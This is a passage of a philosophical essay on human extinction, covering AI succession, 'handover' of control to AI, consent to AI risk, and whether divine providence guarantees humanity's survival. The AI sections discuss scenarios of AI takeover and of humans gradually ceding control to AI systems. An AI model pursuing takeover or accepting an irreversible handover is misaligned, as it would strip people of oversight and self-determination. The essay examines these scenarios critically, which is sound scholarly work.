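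Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final people as statistical units. His diagram shows them as a single block, whereas real people have very unequal access to food, medicine and other essentials. This is a fair criticism. The last people in a rich country might live comfortably on what earlier generations had stored, while those elsewhere might starve. Extinction could therefore involve involuntary harm even if the average person were comfortable.

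Artificial successors could make a gentle end more feasible by running the farms and hospitals until the last human died. Whether they did this for everyone would depend on who controlled them. They might do little to relieve the despair that Scheffler expects in a world without children. A contractualist has to take that despair into account, at least if it affects people who didn't choose it.

### Changing by degrees

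On the fourth route, nobody dies early and nobody has to go without children. Each generation also approves of the next, which might seem to provide all the consent needed.

But each generation can approve of the next change without approving of the eventual result. Parents may be pleased that their daughter has a better memory than theirs, and she may be pleased that her son can connect his brain to a computer. Her parents might still be horrified by their descendants twenty generations later. Their horror wouldn't show that the change is wrong. A medieval peasant might be horrified by us, but we don't think he was entitled to prevent our way of life.

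A more serious worry is that each generation could design the next to approve of whatever came after it. That approval would then be guaranteed, so it would be no evidence that the change was good.

The fourth route could also become coercive. If altered people did nearly all the skilled work, parents who refused to alter their children might condemn them to poverty. Some would give in, and the families of those who didn't might die out.

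Torres thinks this outcome is almost certain. Torres therefore objects that the word "successionism" hides how many people accept replacement, since those who hope for transformed humans accept it too. Torres expects the industry to argue more about which kind of replacement is best than about whether humanity should be replaced.

One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has written that we may become able to alter human biology radically, and that digital human minds might one day help humanity to "transcend its physical limitations". Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone. According to Torres, Yudkowsky has suggested that there might be ethical reasons not to keep biological humans around, and asked whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways".

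These examples are not equally strong. Yudkowsky's question is at least about whether humans should continue, whereas Amodei's remarks are about what humans might become. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and infers that his view leads there by predicting what posthumans would do with us. But hoping for radical enhancement doesn't amount to favouring extinction, just as welcoming cars doesn't amount to favouring road deaths. People who hope for enhancement should still explain what would happen to those who refused it.

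### Who may take the risk for everyone

Several AI companies are building systems that their own leaders think might kill everyone, though no AI company proposes to do so. According to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Even at 10%, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million.

Developing advanced AI could still be a good bet for each of us. Suppose it has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon and a 90% chance of adding twenty years to everyone's life through better medicine. A woman who would otherwise live another 60 years can then expect 72 on average. But she may prefer not to gamble, and the developers have not asked her. A surgeon would have to ask her before operating, even if he thought the operation would lengthen her life by twelve years on average.

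We allow people to impose some risks on others without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, for example. But that risk is small, most people benefit from the roads, and voters can demand lower speed limits. If Hinton is even roughly right, the risk from AI is enormous, and a few companies decide whether to take it.

Their usual defence is that less careful rivals would go on if they stopped. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, but criticises campaigns that tell companies, employees and countries to stop even when others won't. He thinks this could leave us worse off if no global pause comes. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

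Alexander's argument might excuse a company whose presence in the race really makes disaster less likely, but every company can believe this about itself. Even if a company is right, it has shown only that it is the lesser evil, and the people whose lives it endangers still haven't agreed to the risk.

It is not obvious who could agree for them. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that any legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build machines that can replace us. Instead, companies make that decision and then ask for suggestions. Anthropic, for example, helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide its AI. Amodei has said he favours some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, though he expects it to take years to arrange.

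A vote would be better than no vote, and perhaps a majority could decide how much risk from technology everyone should accept, as it does with speed limits. But no majority could authorise killing the minority or forbidding them to have children. For replacement, only each person's own consent seems sufficient. That rules out the first two routes, and a government could offer people the third or fourth but not choose it for them.

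### Whether our killers could be worthy successors

Many people feel that a successor that murdered us could not be a worthy one. In many legal systems, a murderer cannot inherit from his victim. If "worthy" means deserving to inherit, the same principle seems to apply to machines that kill us for our planet.

But the principle applies to the killers, and a civilisation may outlive them by millions of years. Courts sometimes let a murderer's children inherit because the children did nothing wrong. Later generations of machines might be equally innocent. Our ancestors conquered and massacred one another, and may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, but this doesn't make our lives worthless.

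The killing would, however, be strong evidence about the machines' values. Suppose we start out thinking the machines are equally likely to have good or bad values. Suppose also that machines with good values would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and machines with bad values a 50% chance. If the machines then killed everyone, the chance that their values were good would fall from 50% to about 2%.

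This reasoning is less convincing to a strict believer in the total view, who might expect good machines to kill us if that allowed for enough happiness. For everyone else, it weakens Barnett's suggestion that AIs might kill us and go on to build a civilisation as valuable as ours. That would still be possible, but a takeover would be one of the best reasons to doubt that their civilisation would be that valuable.

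### Handing over control

Humans could also give up control of the world and stay alive. Whether they should became a public dispute in October and November 2026.

Alexander defended the idea in an essay that distinguished it from successionism. He defines successionists as people who want AI to take over even if it kills humans or overrides their interests, and handoverists as people who put human interests first but think that trustworthy AIs in control might serve those interests well. He complained that critics confuse the two, though he later acknowledged that the essays he had in mind do distinguish them.

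Alexander sees the state as a service provider, where even a president is supposed to be a public servant. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, we would let them, so he asks why we should refuse robot legislators who did their job better.

Alexander describes five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The first is an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. At present, a would-be dictator needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. If machines replaced them all, whoever commanded the machines could seize power, unless the machines would also refuse. He calls this arrangement "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army's view of itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because that army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

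In the next arrangement, an AI could stand for president, and voters could choose it because it was wiser and more honest than its rivals. In another, each citizen would have an AI that knew their political opinions, negotiated with other citizens' AIs, and could be overruled by the citizen. In the strongest, which he calls "God", people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was trustworthy would let it arrange the world as it saw fit.

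Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that even this optimistic future looks like a kind of dystopia, because we would be kept in comfort but would no longer choose our civilisation's direction. She asks what democracy would mean there, what part the consent of most of humanity plays, and how we could still be useful to one another. She also doubts that we could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

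Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard a handover as one of the better outcomes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support it. The estimate is a rough impression, and Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks when she published her essay. One man who builds AI at a large company told her that a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He sounds resigned, so counting him as a supporter would be misleading.

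Alexander and Teslo are partly discussing different things. Voters who elected an AI president could remove it four years later, and citizens could overrule the AIs that represented them, but nobody could dismiss the god. John Stuart Mill argued that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A permanent handover is worse in one respect, because the people who agreed to it would also be giving up the freedom of everyone born afterwards. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection works well only for the arrangements that people could reverse.

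His two categories also don't cover every case. Shiller wants artificial beings to replace us, but only if we agree, so he is neither a handoverist nor someone who would override human interests. The transformed humans Torres worries about don't fit either category.

The dispute reached the AI companies later in November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei had said that we would want AI to make the decisions in some life-critical cases, but that in many cases we would want to stay in charge even if we made worse decisions.

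Amodei called the accusation absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He wrote that we should not sacrifice self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions. He added that critics confuse an AI that governs the world with one that drives a car or designs a drug. Williams doesn't believe the denial, but Zvi finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Zvi himself objects that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

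Amodei's distinction is sound, but enough small delegations could add up to a large one. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Its human managers only slow it down, so they have a powerful incentive to give up control. If the same thing happened throughout the economy, humans would lose their primacy without ever deciding to give it up. As with the couples whose small families eventually end the species, each choice might be reasonable and free, but nobody would have consented to the result.

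## Whether divine providence rules out human extinction

Many believers have thought that God would never let humanity die out, in which case nobody needs to ask whether human extinction would be a loss. Whether they are right depends on how God governs the world and on what, if anything, God has promised about our future.

### Five accounts of providence

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic thought, holds that everything that happens falls under God's providence, but that God usually governs through created causes. Fire really heats water, and a doctor really cures her patient. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says God does this out of generosity, to give creatures the dignity of being causes, and not because he needs their help. He also thinks God can will that something come about through free choices. If God wills that humanity survive,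 it will certainly survive, perhaps because diplomats freely agree on a treaty.

The Protestant reformer John Calvin stresses God's command over each event. In the *Institutes*, he writes that no drop of rain falls unless God orders it, and he rejects the idea that God merely permits evil. Calvin's God can therefore guarantee any outcome, but if humanity destroyed itself, God would have decreed that too.

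In 1588, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to combine complete divine control with a stronger kind of human freedom. He held that before creating anything, God knew what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. On Molina's view, God could have known beforehand that Petrov would freely do this, and arranged for him to be on duty. Critics ask what could make it true that a person who never existed would have acted in a certain way.

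Open theists deny that God knows in advance everything free people will do, because they think there is not yet any fact to know. The philosopher William James compared such a God to a chess master who can't predict a novice's every move but can be sure of winning. An open theist's God could be just as sure that humanity will survive, provided he is willing to step in if people choose badly.

Process theists, who draw on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, think God persuades but never compels. *A problem in the theology of providence* calls this persuasion a "divine lure" that draws creatures towards harmony and fulfilment. Such a God could urge a general to wait before launching missiles, but could not make the missiles fail.

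| Account | Could God guarantee our survival? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Yes | Through natural causes and free choices, or by a miracle |
| Calvin | Yes | By decreeing every event |
| Molinism | Yes | By choosing situations in which people would freely avoid disaster, or by a miracle |
| Open theism | Yes | By intervening if people choose badly |
| Process theism | No | God can only persuade |

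### The argument for a guarantee

Someone who thinks that God rules out extinction can argue as follows.

1. God can prevent human extinction.
2. God has a purpose, or has made a promise, that requires humanity to last.
3. God achieves his purposes and keeps his promises.

So humanity will last for as long as the purpose or promise requires.

Process theists reject the first premise. Few believers would say that God breaks promises, but some of God's declarations in the Bible are conditional. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, and God spares the city when its people repent. In Jeremiah 18, God warns that he may also withdraw good things he intended for a nation if it turns to evil. God's purposes are even less certain to be fulfilled, since most Christians have believed that God wants everyone to be saved but that some people will not be.

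The second premise is the most difficult. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that if all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, it must at least be possible that God would allow extinction too. He is responding to the thought that God would not let us perish, either because we are made in his image or because Christ's redemption of humanity would have been futile if we perished two thousand years later.

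This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from God's goodness. It is less effective against an appeal to a promise, because God may allow other evils and still keep a promise that humanity will survive.

The theologian Philip Clayton and the literary scholar Steven Knapp offer a more general reason to doubt that God would intervene. *A problem in the theology of providence* summarises their view that if God had prevented even one disaster, such as the tsunami of December 2004, he would have become responsible for preventing every other. This would mean that God could not stop a pandemic from killing everyone after letting so many others kill millions. But if God holds back so that people can act freely in a predictable world, he would have less reason to hold back when nobody would be left to act. Saving the species once might serve that purpose better than letting it die out.

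A divine purpose might also not require humans. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution tends to reach the same solutions repeatedly. One form of photosynthesis, for example, has evolved 65 times, and he thinks sophisticated intelligence was also very likely to appear. If he is right, a God who wanted creatures capable of knowing him could let humans die out and wait for another intelligent species to evolve. The argument that providence guarantees human survival therefore works best if God has promised something to humans in particular.

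### The promise after the flood

In Genesis 8:21, after a flood has killed everyone except Noah's family, God resolves never again to destroy every living creature "as I have done". In the next verse he adds that seedtime and harvest will not cease as long as the earth endures. In 9:11 he promises Noah that no flood will ever again destroy all life.

The last of these promises is only about floods. The first may be wider, since "as I have done" could mean either "by a flood" or "as I did this time". The rabbis of the Talmud saw this ambiguity. In the tractate *Zevachim*, the kings of the nations hear a terrible noise as God gives the law at Sinai, and fear another flood. The prophet Balaam reminds them that God has sworn not to send one. When they ask whether he might send a flood of fire, Balaam answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. The Christian letter 2 Peter seems less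 reassuring, because it says that water destroyed the earlier world and that God is keeping the present one for fire.

Even on the wider reading, God promises only that he himself will not destroy us, not that he will stop us from destroying ourselves. How much this distinction matters depends on which account of providence is correct. For an open theist, a nuclear war could be entirely our own doing. For Calvin, God would have decreed the war, so it is harder to see how he would have kept the promise if it killed everyone.

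The verse about harvests may be the best evidence for a guarantee, because harvests require farmers. If a war killed everyone, summer and winter would continue, but nobody would sow or reap. Still, the verse may only be a poetic way of saying that nature will remain regular, since harvests have often failed in particular places without anyone concluding that God had lied.

God also promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars. In *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, a Catholic priest suggests that we might take this literally, now that astronomers estimate there are at least two trillion galaxies. One of his readers puts the number of stars at 300 billion trillion, which is 3 million times the 10¹⁷ future lives in Parfit's comparison, and infers that humanity must eventually spread to other galaxies. But in Deuteronomy 1:10, Moses tells the Israelites that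 they are already as numerous as the stars, which would mean that God kept this promise more than two thousand years ago.

### Whether anyone must be alive when Christ returns

Christians say in the Nicene and Apostles' creeds that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Paul tells the Thessalonians that those who are still alive will be caught up together with the dead to meet Christ. So if Paul is right, someone must be alive when Christ comes.

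In his *Enchiridion*, Augustine allows that "the living" in the creed might mean the righteous and "the dead" the unrighteous. That reading would remove the implication from the creeds, though Paul's letter is hard to read in the same way.

In Matthew 24:22, Jesus describes a time of such suffering that nobody would survive unless God cut it short for the sake of the elect. The verse comes closer than anything in Genesis to saying that God would prevent human extinction. But Jesus has just been talking about people fleeing Judaea, and many scholars connect the passage at least partly with the Roman siege of Jerusalem in AD 70. In that case, "nobody" may mean nobody in the region.

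Riedener thinks the Bible makes self-inflicted extinction "a very live option". He cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle shortly before the earth and the heavens disappear. This passage doesn't support him very well, because God ends the war and the saints are not among the dead. The armies surround the saints' camp, but fire from heaven consumes them before they can destroy it.

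These passages therefore give Christians some reason to think that humanity will survive until an appointed end. But they give no reason to think it will survive on Earth for long, since Christ might return next year. They also do not imply that many people will be alive when he returns, since a dozen survivors would be enough to make Paul's words true.

Torres (2017) claims that Christianity and Islam are incompatible with the possibility of human extinction, because both teach that everyone has an immortal soul and will live for ever in heaven or hell. If resurrected people are still human, then in a sense humanity can never end. But that would still be true if a virus killed everyone next week, so it doesn't rule out such an event.

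Aquinas thought a human being consists of soul and body together, and wrote in his commentary on 1 Corinthians that "my soul is not I". So on his view, if everyone died and the resurrection came a million years later, there would be souls during that time but no people. This would not be terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* would not have disappeared for good, but it would look the same to anyone observing during that time.

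### A priest and a former Catholic

The priest who wrote about Abraham's stars thinks Christians can no longer take humanity's survival for granted. He argues that before 1945 no generation could do much to harm our long-term prospects, so it was enough to trust in God. The theologians who formulated Christian doctrine had never heard of a weapon that could kill everyone. He thinks Christian faith must now take account of our power to do so, much as people who trust God with their health have learned that what they eat also matters.

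The Church teaches that God calls each person to a good life but that a person can refuse. The priest suggests that humanity as a whole may be able to refuse too. He also draws on theologians who argue that the date of Christ's return depends partly on what people do. Tertullian wrote that the early Christians prayed for the end to be delayed, and 2 Peter says that God is waiting because he wants everyone to have time to repent. The priest asks what entitles believers to assume that Christ would return just in time to stop us from destroying ourselves, as if the end of the world were "history's safety net".

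He overstates how new his position is when he says that Aquinas thought it impossible to suppose a cosmos without humanity. In *On Truth*, however, Aquinas calls it impossible for things to exist without any mind, human or divine. He readily supposes a world without human minds, since God would still know the things in it.

A reader who grew up Catholic but had left the Church replied that the priest's view contradicts the basic teachings of Christianity. Christ will judge the living, Paul expects some people to be "left", and Christ promised that the gates of Hades would not prevail against his Church. None of this could come true if humanity died out first. The reader also rejected the comparison with individuals. Christians believe that some people will be lost because they find this in scripture, and theologians then try to reconcile it with God's love, but scripture does not tell them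 that the species might be lost. He thought the idea of humanity destroying itself came from secular thinkers and that Christians could not adopt it while remaining Christian.

Another reader tried to reconcile certainty about humanity's survival with the role of human effort. When he began writing his comment, he was certain that he would finish it, and that he would do so through his own effort. A prophecy that humanity will survive might come true through what humans do in the same way. The former Catholic replied that a prophecy is also about what God will do. In his view, Christians can't treat God as someone who started the world and then left it alone, so if everyone died too soon, both God and humanity would have failed.

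The former Catholic seems right about what scripture implies. If Paul meant what he appears to mean, a Christian can't accept that the last human might die centuries before Christ returns. The priest replied that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the road, but this doesn't answer the point, because God has not promised them a safe crossing.

Yet the priest could concede the point and keep most of what he cares about. If the date of Christ's return can move, God could bring it forward when humanity was about to destroy itself. The prophecy would come true, but history would be far shorter than it might have been. We could still lose the millions of years in which the priest hopes saints will live, sinners will find forgiveness and composers will write music we can't imagine.

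### Kaufman and the bomb

The American theologian Gordon Kaufman had gone further in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985). Christians had traditionally expected God to end history as the climax of his plan, but a nuclear war would be a human act that completed no one's plan. Kaufman thought it irresponsible for believers to assume either that God would prevent such a war or that it would be God's will. According to *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On*, a recent reassessment, he thought it self-evident that our situation was new.

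He concluded that Christians should revise their idea of God. He identified God with the physical, biological and historical processes that produced and sustain human life, rather than with a ruler outside the world. On this account, a nuclear war would be a disaster for God as well as for us, and we could not rely on God to stop it.

Nuclear weapons gave humans a new power without reducing God's. An all-powerful God who could have stopped the armies of 1914 could also stop a missile. Someone who still believed in such a God after two world wars had no obvious reason to give up that belief over a third that had not happened. Even if the belief makes some people careless, that is not evidence against it.

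Kaufman's idea of God as a process removes the guarantee against human extinction, but only because a process can't make promises. Believers who think God has promised to preserve humanity will say that Kaufman is describing something other than their God. His practical warning is more convincing. A president with nuclear weapons who felt sure that God would never allow a nuclear war would be more dangerous than one who did not.

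### Judaism and Islam

Jewish writers have disagreed about how long the world will last. In the Talmudic tractate *Sanhedrin*, Rav Katina says it will exist for six thousand years and then lie desolate for a thousand. By the Jewish calendar, the six thousandth year ends in 2240. Maimonides, the medieval philosopher, thought the world would never end. In the *Guide of the Perplexed*, he argues that God could destroy it, but he finds no reason in scripture to think God will. He reads the prophets' descriptions of darkened stars and a shaken earth as figures of speech for the fall of kingdoms.

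Maimonides's view comes closer than any of the Christian texts to implying that humanity will survive forever, though the world could last without people. Rav Katina's saying offers little reassurance about human survival after 2240. Neither suggests that people can be careless. In the tractate *Shabbat*, the rabbis warn against standing in a dangerous place and expecting a miracle, because the miracle may not come.

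In the Quran, the end of the world is certain, and only God knows when it will happen. According to 39:68, a trumpet will sound and everyone in the heavens and on earth will fall dead, except those whom God spares. At a second blast, the dead will rise. So in Islam, God's plan includes near-universal death, which God then reverses. In a saying collected in *Sahih Muslim*, Muhammad adds that the end will come upon the worst of people, which implies that some humans will survive until then.

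But God makes no promise in these texts to keep humanity going for any particular length of time. According to Quran 4:133, he could do away with humankind and bring others in its place if he wished. The verse describes God's power and doesn't predict what he will do, but it would be odd if he had already promised never to do it. A Muslim can therefore be confident that history will end when God decides, and still accept that he might end it through a nuclear war.

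### Worlds that end and begin again

Many Hindu texts describe a world that God or the gods repeatedly create and dissolve. In the *Vishnu Purana*, one day in the life of the creator Brahma lasts 4.32 billion years and contains a thousand cycles of four ages. We live in the last and worst age of a cycle. This age lasts 432,000 years and by the usual reckoning began in 3102 BC. When it ends, Vishnu will come to restore justice, and the people who remain will be the seeds of a better age. At the end of Brahma's day, fire will consume the world. Brahma will sleep through an equally long night and then create it again.

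Someone who accepts this account has strong grounds to think that humans will survive the present age, which has about 427,000 years left. They should also expect humans to vanish eventually, but no extinction would be permanent, because the next world will contain people too.

Early Buddhists shared much of this cosmology but did not believe in a creator who governs the world. One of the Buddha's discourses, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, describes how humanity nearly destroys itself. A king fails to help the poor, and poverty leads to theft, then to killing and lying, while the human lifespan shrinks from 80,000 years to ten. Finally, for seven days, people mistake one another for wild beasts and kill one another. A few hide in forests and on islands. When they come out, they embrace and resolve not to kill, and the human lifespan gradually lengthens again.

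In this story, the survivors save themselves without help from outside humanity. They decide to hide and then to stop killing, although the discourse treats the outcome as part of a natural pattern. A Buddhist who took the pattern as a reliable forecast would expect humanity to survive its worst war, but with nearly everyone alive at the time killed.

### The Idle Argument

If God has guaranteed our survival, one might conclude that we needn't do anything about nuclear weapons or dangerous AI. This inference resembles the Idle Argument, an ancient puzzle that Cicero reports in *On Fate*. According to the argument, when you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

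The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that everything is fated, replied that fate can link one event to another. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent. Calling the doctor may be as much a part of your fate as recovering. So even if something will happen, it doesn't follow that it will happen whatever we do.

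In the Acts of the Apostles, for example, Paul is on a ship in a storm, and an angel assures him that nobody on board will die. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul tells the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone reaches land. Paul trusts the promise completely but still thinks the crew's actions matter.

*Christians and effective altruism* reviews a book for Christian readers which suggests that God may use our efforts to save humanity, as he used Mary's obedience and even Judas's treachery. The reviewer objects that if God would certainly have saved us anyway, those efforts make no difference to humanity's survival, a difficulty that Chrysippus doesn't settle. And if we should do useless work in case God has chosen us as his tools, the same reasoning could justify almost any project.

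The answer depends on how God keeps his promise. He may have ensured that people will take the necessary precautions. In that case, the precautions do save us, just as Petrov's judgement may have prevented a war even if God arranged for him to be on duty. Alternatively, God may be ready to save us by some other means if we do nothing. Then our efforts make no difference to whether humanity survives, but they may greatly affect how much it suffers first. Paul's shipmates, for example, all survived but lost their ship. The reviewer imagines God allowing civilisation to collapse because that was the only way to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone.

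We usually can't tell which of these God would do, so a guarantee doesn't make it safe to be idle. Calvin makes a similar point about individuals when he writes that the God who has fixed the length of our lives has also given us the means to protect them, and that we should use those means. When the devil urges Jesus to jump from the top of the temple and quotes a psalm promising that angels will catch him, Jesus replies that one should not put God to the test. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, a man asks whether to tie up his camel or trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to do both.

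Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. A Christian may believe that whatever happens on the roads is part of God's plan, and may take comfort from this, but must still stop at red lights and check the brakes. We don't know God's purposes, so we can't use them to decide how to drive. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident without taking due care is in a sense guilty of homicide. If providence doesn't excuse carelessness that endangers one pedestrian, Riedener sees no reason why it should when the whole species is at risk.

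His comparison is effective against a vague trust that all will be well, but less effective against someone who relies on a specific promise. God has never promised that pedestrians won't die, and over a million people die on the roads every year. The voyage in Acts is a better comparison because God makes a promise and people still need to act.

In a footnote, Riedener also rejects the suggestion that faith might justify a little less caution. He thinks the position that Christians should check their brakes half as often as atheists would be unstable, and that God's existence must warrant either full caution or none. This seems wrong, because a person can be fairly sure of a promise without being certain of it, and can reasonably adjust precautions to that degree of confidence.

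### What a 90% guarantee is worth

Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of human extinction this century by a tenth of a percentage point if God had made no guarantee against it. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would in that case save 8 million lives on average, at a cost of $1,250 each, not counting future generations.

Now suppose that a believer is 90% confident that God would prevent any such disaster. There is still a 10% chance that the programme is needed, so its expected benefit falls to a tenth of what it was. It saves 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. A government willing to spend $1 million to save a life should fund the programme unless it is more than about 99.9% sure that God would prevent the disaster. If it also counted the 10¹⁷ lives of a long future, it would have to be even more certain to justify not funding the programme.

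This calculation probably gives the guarantee too much weight, because it assumes that God would stop the disaster before anyone died. The texts support a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the believer is 90% confident only that God would preserve a remnant of 1% of humanity. If the believer is right, a disaster that would otherwise have killed everyone would still kill 7.92 billion people.

| What the believer expects with 90% confidence | Lives of people alive today saved by the programme, on average |
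|---|---|
| No guarantee at all | 8 million |
| God would prevent the disaster | 800,000 |
| God would let the disaster happen but save 1% | 7.93 million |

A guarantee that some humans will survive hardly changes how much a precaution is worth to people alive today. The guarantee matters more to a longtermist, because the survivors might rebuild and have a long future, but a believer would still have to be confident that God would give the survivors time to do so.

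### What believers expect

There is little direct evidence about how many people believe in a guarantee. *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, a 2009 paper by Bruce Tonn, reports a web survey of almost 600 people, of whom 45% thought humans would become extinct. Many of these expected it within 500 to 1,000 years, and others in 5,000 years or more. People who called themselves secular were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Torres quotes Tonn as finding that Christians "overwhelmingly do not believe that humans will become extinct". People who answer a web survey about the future may not be typical, and Protestants who rejected extinction might have been thinking of eternal life rather than of God preventing a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

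Many believers expect the present world to end. In April 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether we are living in the end times, and 39% said we are. The figure was 63% among evangelical Protestants, 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, and 27% among Catholics. Of all adults, 55% said Jesus will return to Earth, but only 10% thought he definitely or probably would in their lifetime. One in five expected conditions to get worse until he came, while 3% expected them to improve.

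An earlier Pew poll from 2010, which Torres cites, found that 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that this belief has collapsed. The later one let people say they weren't sure whether he would return in their lifetime, and 27% did.

In the most detailed recent study, *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. According to IFLScience, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to think a divine force would cause the end, and tended to see it as a step towards something better.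 But most people in every group thought humans would also play a part.

Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. People who thought humans would cause the end saw these risks as more serious. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action against them. The press release about the study, UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, describes this second group as less likely to support preventive measures.

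That summary makes them sound more complacent than the evidence warrants. The extreme actions were spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. A person could oppose all three and still want stricter controls on dangerous viruses. The study also can't show that belief in a divine ending causes anyone to do less, although the pattern remained when Billet and his colleagues controlled for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism. They were puzzled that people who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate the risks but also more willing to take extreme action against them.

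## How bad extinction would be if God exists

Believers who accept that God might let humanity end can still disagree about how bad that would be. Some think causing our own extinction would be among the gravest sins. Others expect the dead to rise and live forever, so they see the end of the species as a fairly small event.

### Three Thomist reasons

Riedener belongs to the first group. He takes his premises from Aquinas, though he thinks most Christians could accept some version of them. He considers only extinction that humans cause and that leaves no other intelligent beings in our place.

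One of Riedener's reasons comes from natural law. Aquinas thought we can't know God's plan directly but can infer some of it from our natural inclinations, much as we know the sun by its rays. Like all things, we are inclined to stay in existence. Like other animals, we are inclined to mate and bring up our young. Unlike them, we are also inclined to seek the truth about God. Aquinas approved of celibacy for some people, so not everyone must have children, but humanity as a whole has a duty to reproduce. Riedener concludes that if we drove ourselves extinct, we would fail collectively, in every respect at once, and with no chance to try again.

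Christian history suggests an awkward objection. Paul told the Corinthians he wished everyone were unmarried like him, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought having children was evil. Riedener mentions both in a footnote. Augustine is harder to set aside, since Aquinas relied on him constantly. In *On the Good of Marriage*, Augustine answers people who ask how the human race would survive if everyone gave up sex. He says he wishes everyone would give it up, provided they did so out of love and sincere faith, because the City of God would fill sooner and the end of the world would come faster.

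Riedener could reply that Augustine's celibates have reached humanity's goal, whereas people who destroy themselves in a war have missed it. That seems right, but it implies that our duty is to reach the goal, and that preserving the species matters only as a means to it.

Riedener also thinks self-caused extinction would be a form of pride. Aquinas considered pride the gravest sin because the proud defy God, rather than falling short through weakness or ignorance. They reach for powers that don't belong to them, such as deciding who lives and who dies. If weapons or machines we couldn't control wiped us out, we would have overestimated our mastery of them. We would also have prevented perhaps 10¹⁷ people from ever living.

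But a disaster can happen without anyone wanting godlike power. A government may keep nuclear weapons because it fears its neighbours, and a tired technician may leave a laboratory door open. Neither failure is pride in the usual sense. Preventing births isn't always proud either. A couple who stop at two children prevent births on a small scale, and Riedener suggests that God's command to love ourselves and our families might authorise that choice. It could even be proud to believe that we must personally secure humanity's future for the next billion years.

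Finally, Riedener argues that extinction would destroy the most valuable part of the material creation. For Aquinas, humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God, and this is what makes us God's image. Aquinas sees a difference in kind between a world of flourishing societies and a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, while a utilitarian sees only a difference of degree.

The word "material" matters because Aquinas also believed in a vast number of angels, who are more like God than we are. Angels and human souls would survive our extinction, so there would still be minds that know God. Creation would lose only the creatures that combine such a mind with a body, and it would regain them when the dead rose. This argument is therefore strongest for someone who accepts Aquinas's ranking of creatures but doesn't believe in angels or the resurrection of the dead, and few Christians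 fit that description.

### Why prevention would be a strict duty

Someone could agree that extinction would be terrible and still regard preventing it as a kind of charity. Aquinas thought charity should favour the people closest to us, so a charitable Christian might feed hungry neighbours rather than try to help people in the distant future.

Riedener replies that preventing extinction is a perfect negative duty, not charity. A perfect negative duty is a strict duty not to do something, like the duty not to kill. Giving generously to the poor can't make up for a killing. It also doesn't matter when the victim dies, so setting a trap that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as setting one that will kill someone next month.

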